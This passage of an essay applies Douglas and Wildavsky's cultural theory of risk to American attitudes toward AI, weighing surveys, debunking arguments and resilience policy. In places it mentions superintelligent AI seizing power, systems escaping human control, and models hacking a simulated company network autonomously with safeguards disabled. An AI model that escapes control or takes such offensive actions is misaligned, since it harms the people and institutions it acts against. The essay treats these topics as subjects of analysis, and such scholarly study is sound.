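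### Values, parties and AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues ran the closest test for AI in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and published it in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students in computing and analytics, most of whom worked in technology. They adapted Kahan's questions on individualism and egalitarianism, and asked about AI in general and six uses of it.

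Individualists were more supportive of AI, as the theory predicts. Egalitarians tend to be wary of new technologies, but they were also more supportive of AI, and among the public their support extended even to autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. That is plausible, since someone might trust an algorithm more than a prejudiced loan officer. If so, the theory cannot predict who will fear AI until we know what people think AI does to the social order.

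The effect sizes are hard to attribute to Douglas's theory. A model that included age, sex, politics and similar characteristics explained 13 percent of the variation in whether people expected to benefit from AI. When the researchers added four values, it explained 27 percent, but two of those values, risk aversion and skepticism about technology, do not come from the cultural theory. The skepticism scale includes the statement "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies," which is close to asking about AI directly. The survey also measured support and expected benefit rather than fear.

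The results for conservatives gave some support to the prediction about hierarchists. Conservatives were less favorable to AI in general but more favorable to its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons, where it serves established authority. Castelo and Ward (2021) had also linked conservatism with aversion to AI.

The party difference in overall concern has since closed. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise concluded from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI was not a polarized issue.

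Political ideology divides Americans less over AI science than over climate science. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of between 1,500 and 1,750 Americans how far they trusted scientists in different fields to be competent, careful and honest. Ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in views of climate science in 2023, but 7 percent for AI science in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025. This is indirect evidence about risk, because people can trust AI scientists and still fear AI, but it is consistent with the polls.

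If AI had followed the pattern of nanotechnology, Americans should have divided over it as they learned more. Instead, Republicans and Democrats grew closer in their overall concern. But party is not the same as worldview, and people who are equally concerned can fear different things. A Republican may worry that AI could undermine the police, while a Democrat may worry that the police could misuse it. The cultural theory is about which dangers people select, so a question about overall concern cannot test it.

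Political differences do appear over one specific danger, AI's effect on jobs. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) studied what 6,056 Americans and Canadians believed about AI's effects on workers and consumers. They found that these beliefs already correlated with party preferences and predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) dates the survey to November 2023 and describes four types of respondent: those who expect AI to complement workers, those who expect it to replace them, skeptics who doubt its effects, and the uncertain.

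Respondents who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. This combination is hard to assign to one worldview. Automation taxes sound egalitarian, while restrictions on immigration protect a group's outer boundary, which hierarchists might favor. A simpler explanation is that these respondents expect all three policies to protect jobs.

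More recent evidence also suggests that jobs are a special case. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, a gap that disappeared once the researchers accounted for education. The only party difference that education and work could not explain was in people's perceived risk of losing their jobs. Gallup also found in 2026 that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI, including its effect on jobs. Young adults are often just starting their careers, so their change in attitude might reflect their economic position as much as their values.

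### Disagreement over facts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, and to find where optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 percent concerned values. If worldviews shape fears of AI, one might expect more of the disagreement to be about values.

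The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where about a third of the disagreements were over values, though that debate was small.

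Koçak and colleagues note that accounts based on worldviews would not predict this pattern. But Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that people who want different societies come to believe in different dangers, and Kahan describes the resulting conflict as "not over values, but over facts." Two people whose worldviews had shaped their forecasts would sound much like LeCun and Yampolskiy. The podcast study records the reasons people give but doesn't explain why they hold them, so it provides little evidence for or against the cultural theory. It does show that anyone who wants to settle the argument over extinction will mostly have to discuss forecasts and causes.

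### Warnings from the border and the center

An AI-safety group might resemble what *Risk and Culture* calls a sect, a group of equals united against an outside threat. This is an inference from the book. Extinction fits the comparison well because it is the extreme case of global, irreversible damage. William Benzon's account of a "counter culture" around AI risk is related, but a counterculture need not consist of equals or depend on a shared danger.

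The organization of these groups fits the idea of a sect less well. Members of a sect are equals, but the founder of LessWrong could ban discussion of Roko's Basilisk. Many AI-safety organizations have directors and salaried staff, and many safety researchers work for the companies whose products worry them. To show that a particular group is a sect, researchers would need to study how its members join, quarrel and leave, because the members' prediction of a catastrophe is not enough evidence.

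Events in 2026 made this reading harder to maintain. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. These companies belong to the center, where *Risk and Culture* would lead us to expect calm.

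A defender of the theory could call the employees a border group inside the center, but this would not explain why their bosses agreed with them. The defender could add that the bosses are hierarchists who want the proper authorities to manage a danger. Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) give this some support. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Marris and colleagues expected hierarchists to favor expert committees and universal safety standards, and measures like these would leave the companies in business. But calling the bosses hierarchists means giving up the 1982 book's most distinctive prediction, that alarm about irreversible catastrophe is characteristic of border groups.

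Other explanations don't involve worldviews. People who build AI may have seen things that alarmed them, and leading companies may gain from rules that slow their rivals.

The theory can accommodate the warnings and still make predictions if it predicts which remedies people favor. People at the center who fear a catastrophe should want inspectors and standards that leave their institutions in charge. Border groups who fear the same catastrophe should want to take the technology away from those institutions. This version would fit the survey evidence. Brenot and colleagues concluded from studies in several countries that worldviews predict preferred policies better than they predict ratings of risk. It could also be proved wrong, for instance if egalitarian campaigners were content to let the industry regulate itself.

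To test this version, researchers would have to measure worldviews separately from opinions about AI. They could give Kahan's questions to employees who signed the letter and to colleagues who did not, then ask both groups what they want done. If they instead call executives hierarchists for requesting rules and campaigners sectarians for being frightened, the theory will fit any result and therefore predict nothing.

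## Does explaining a fear of AI show that it is unfounded?

Suppose the cultural theory passed those tests, and people's worldviews predicted very well which AI risks worry them. We would learn something about people, but some critics of AI warnings reason as if we would also learn that the danger from AI is imaginary.

This question combines three others: why a danger gets public attention, why a particular person believes in it, and whether it is real. In the case of asbestos, the public heard little about the danger for a long time, partly because the industries that profited from asbestos resisted the medical statisticians who exposed it, as Adams recounts. A worker might have believed in the danger because a friend fell ill, or just because he distrusted his employer. Neither the lack of publicity nor his distrust affected what the fibers did to his lungs. Marchant and Stevens (2017),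 in *Resilience*, a law review article on governing new technologies, write that hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, from asbestos.

Douglas's theories are about attention and belief, so a critic who uses them needs a further argument to show whether a danger is real.

### From an old pattern to a false alarm

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) moves quickly from explaining where the fear of AI comes from to dismissing it, though without using Douglas. Thelot compares warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world and finds six stages in both: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone, and researchers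 rescue humanity by learning to control it. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties."

The AI story fits Thelot's six stages less closely than it seems to. Its prophecy that machines will free us from our mortal bodies comes from optimists, while its warning about our survival comes from pessimists, so nobody need believe the whole story. A bigger problem is that the six stages also fit dangers that could easily be real. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found such an asteroid, their warning would follow the pattern closely, and it would be foolish to ignore it for that reason.

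Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry, but it also disputes the case for danger directly. One target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a machine far more intelligent than humans might take over the world. Grba objects that Bostrom never explains how such a machine would come about, and that software built to pursue one goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The second objection is weak, because Bostrom worries that a machine would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had. Still, it addresses Bostrom's argument itself, so its merit does not depend on whether science fiction influenced AI researchers.

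A more careful critic could accept the religious parallels and treat them as a reason to be less confident in predictions of AI catastrophe. Predictions that the world is about to end have a terrible record, so anyone who makes another should have to show why theirs is different. Climate scientists can point to decades of models that projected warming fairly accurately. AI researchers have a worse record. They have promised more than they delivered, and their funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the early 1990s. This critic can still think AI is dangerous for other reasons, such as companies handing decisions to systems that maximize profit at the expense of people's other needs.

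Citing a track record is much better than pointing to a resemblance, because a track record is evidence of how well a method works. But nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failed predictions, even if some of the warnings had been reasonable. The record on AI has also changed, as forecasters in recent years have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

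### The debunking argument

A debunking explanation is an account of why people hold a belief, offered as a reason to doubt that belief. This kind of argument can be made about the fear of AI.

1. People fear AI because the fear meets a need or follows an old pattern, such as a group's need for an outside enemy or a culture's habit of expecting the end of the world.
2. This cause would make people afraid whether or not AI was dangerous.
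3. The fact that people fear AI is therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous.
4. AI is therefore not dangerous.

The argument that explaining a fear of AI shows it is unfounded depends on the claim that people would hold the fear whether or not the danger existed. Showing that the fear resembles a religious story, or suits the group that holds it, does not establish this claim. A miners' union may gain members by warning that mines are unsafe, and still warn more often about the mines that are. Even if people would fear AI regardless, it would follow only that their fear is not evidence of danger, not that AI is safe.

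The arithmetic is easier to see with invented numbers. If 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous and the other 900 are harmless, one picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before we learn anything else about it.

| What we learn about a technology | True of how many of the 100 dangerous ones | True of how many of the 900 harmless ones | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
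| People warn about it, and would do so regardless | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| People warn about it, and do so twice as readily when the danger is real | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| It fails a test that dangerous technologies are nine times likelier to fail | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In the top row, people warn about 80 percent of technologies whether or not the danger is real, so the chance of danger stays at 10 percent. Learning that their warnings are worthless as evidence gives us no reason to go below that. The middle row is probably closer to ordinary life. These people raise many false alarms, and culture might explain many of them, but their warnings are still some evidence of danger. The test provides much stronger evidence because its result depends heavily on whether the danger is real.

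The table also treats a warning as a signal without reasons, like a siren. But people who warn about AI usually give reasons, and others can check those reasons whatever people's motives for giving them.

### Hacking's objections and Douglas's reply

Ian Hacking's 1982 review of *Risk and Culture* gives several reasons to doubt that modern fears have so little to do with the facts. The book cites the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda who believe that drinking milk too soon after eating vegetables contaminates the cows. The rule helps keep the Hima apart from the farmers who live among them. Hacking replied that vegetables in a Hima stomach do not generally make cows sick, whereas most modern pollutants cause discomfort or disease. He complained that Douglas and Wildavsky drew many distinctions but did not emphasize this one.

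Hacking added that new technologies create entirely new dangers. An island in the Thames processed liquefied natural gas, and a British government report of 1978 put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year. Hacking doubted that anyone needed sociology to explain why people were scared. He argued much the same about nuclear weapons, which Americans had lived with for decades. He thought the new arms race had done more than any social cause to revive the fear of them. If he was right, the fear grew when the danger grew, which we would not expect if people held it regardless of the danger.

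Fears do not always follow dangers so closely. By Hacking's account, popular agitation about pollution began around 1965, when pollution was often less bad than before, and London had seen its last great smog in 1962. So we have to investigate how sensitive each fear is to the facts, because we can't infer it from the theory.

Hacking also suggested that alarmed groups might be useful. He wrote that where new technologies interact in unforeseen ways, we may need border groups to "force new dangers into our consciousness before we are destroyed." A group that wants to find dangers will raise false alarms, but it will also look in places where contented people do not. Its motive explains why it went looking, but others still have to check whether the dangers it reports are real.

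Douglas rejected the use of her work to debunk fears. In *Risk and Blame* (1992), a collection of her essays and lectures, she insisted that the dangers she wrote about were real, and that her subject was how people use them to assign blame. The Lele, for example, feared lightning and bronchitis, which do kill people. Douglas did not discuss AI, but her approach would lead us to ask why some people blame a future catastrophe on greedy companies and others on foreign rivals or careless governments. They could all be right that a catastrophe is coming.

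Adams goes further and argues that all risk is perceived, because risk concerns the future and the future exists only in the imagination. Nobody can observe the future, but some beliefs about risk are still wrong. Adams relies on this when he attacks the claim that Britain's seat-belt law saved 60,000 lives in 25 years. That would be 2,400 lives a year, more than the number of car occupants who died each year before the law.

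### Explaining the skeptics too

If explaining why people fear AI were enough to dismiss the fear, explaining why others don't fear it would be enough to dismiss their confidence. Douglas and Wildavsky hold that people at the center expect the future to be like the past, which could explain some of that confidence. An executive who calls AI safe may also have investors to please. If such people would call AI safe whatever the facts, their reassurance leaves the chance in the example at 10 percent, just as the warnings did when they would have been given regardless.

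Thelot's essay interprets the fear of extinction as a symptom, yet warns in earnest that facial recognition misidentifies Black and brown faces and that hiring software excludes disabled applicants. The cultural theory can also explain these worries, because it expects egalitarians to object to unfair power. That explanation would be a poor reason to dismiss the worries, and Thelot rightly supports them by describing what existing systems do. People who want to dismiss the fear of extinction should likewise argue about what future systems could do.

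Hacking gives an example from the other side of the nuclear debate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for *Acceptable Risk*, a book on how to make decisions about dangerous technologies, and routed the money through the nuclear division of the chemical company Union Carbide. Hacking thought environmentalists who learned this were bound to lump the book with industry propaganda, but he judged from its contents that it was an independent assessment.

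The theorists are biased too. Douglas and Wildavsky titled one chapter "Assessment is biased," and near the end of the book they admit to a "bias towards the center." If bias were enough to refute a view, it would refute their own. Someone who consistently discounts views because of bias will end up discounting everyone's, and will then need some other way to find out whether AI is dangerous.

### What tests can add

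The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one such way. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the UK institute has built. It has stronger security controls than the small network that an AI model first defeated in April 2026, and the institute did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. This failure helps make the test informative because it shows that success depended on a model's abilities.

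The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), however, Hong and colleagues report a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the fear that the chatbots of the time could turn amateurs into competent laboratory workers. The trial provides little evidence about newer models, or about what trained people could do with them.

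Neither study settles whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That also depends on whether AI systems will pursue harmful aims of their own, whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and whether societies could recover from the damage. Nobody has real numbers to put in a table like the one above. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have no similar past events or precise model to work from. Their estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism both of people who state a precise probability of doom and of people who are sure that the probability is tiny.

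### Resilience instead of prediction

Douglas and Wildavsky faced the same difficulty at the end of *Risk and Culture*. Since nobody can foresee every danger, they recommended resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. They borrowed an argument from ecology, that an organism equipped for specific dangers responds poorly to new ones, and called for central institutions that can adapt. Hacking complained that this conclusion "in no way follows from their analysis," and he was right. We cannot infer from a theory of how people select dangers which institutions would survive them best, and Hacking's alternative, multiplying border groups, would have been as good a conclusion.

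Wildavsky later argued for resilience in its own right in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he described safety as something that people discover, largely by trial and error. Marchant and Stevens credit him with this idea when they recommend exploring new technologies while staying ready to respond to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor took their definition of resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, from Marchant and Stevens. *AI as Normal Technology* does not cite Wildavsky, so the connection with him is indirect. But the resemblance is sometimes close, as when *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction."

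In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands rely on a single chokepoint and gain a few months at most, because the main techniques are well known and freely available models soon catch up. If governments rely on the chokepoint and it fails, the damage will be greater. They prefer paying people to report software flaws, helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defenses, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures work against attackers with or without AI, so people who disagree about AI can support them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not good at work that requires many agencies to cooperate in this way.

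In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and wrote that it "must become central." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organizations to reassess their resilience in response to the Zero Energy test, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

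Resilience suits some dangers better than others. Marchant and Stevens concede that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They would apply precaution to the genetic modification of flu viruses, since an escaped virus could cause such harm. They chose resilience for AI because in 2017 they considered the risks of superintelligence "diffuse and distant." Their choice therefore depended on a judgment about how dangerous AI was, even though resilience was meant to let people avoid making that judgment.

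Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related problem in *AI as Normal Technology*. Some of the measures they propose, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for cyberattacks, because companies usually recover from them, but governments could not change course after a takeover of the kind Bostrom describes.
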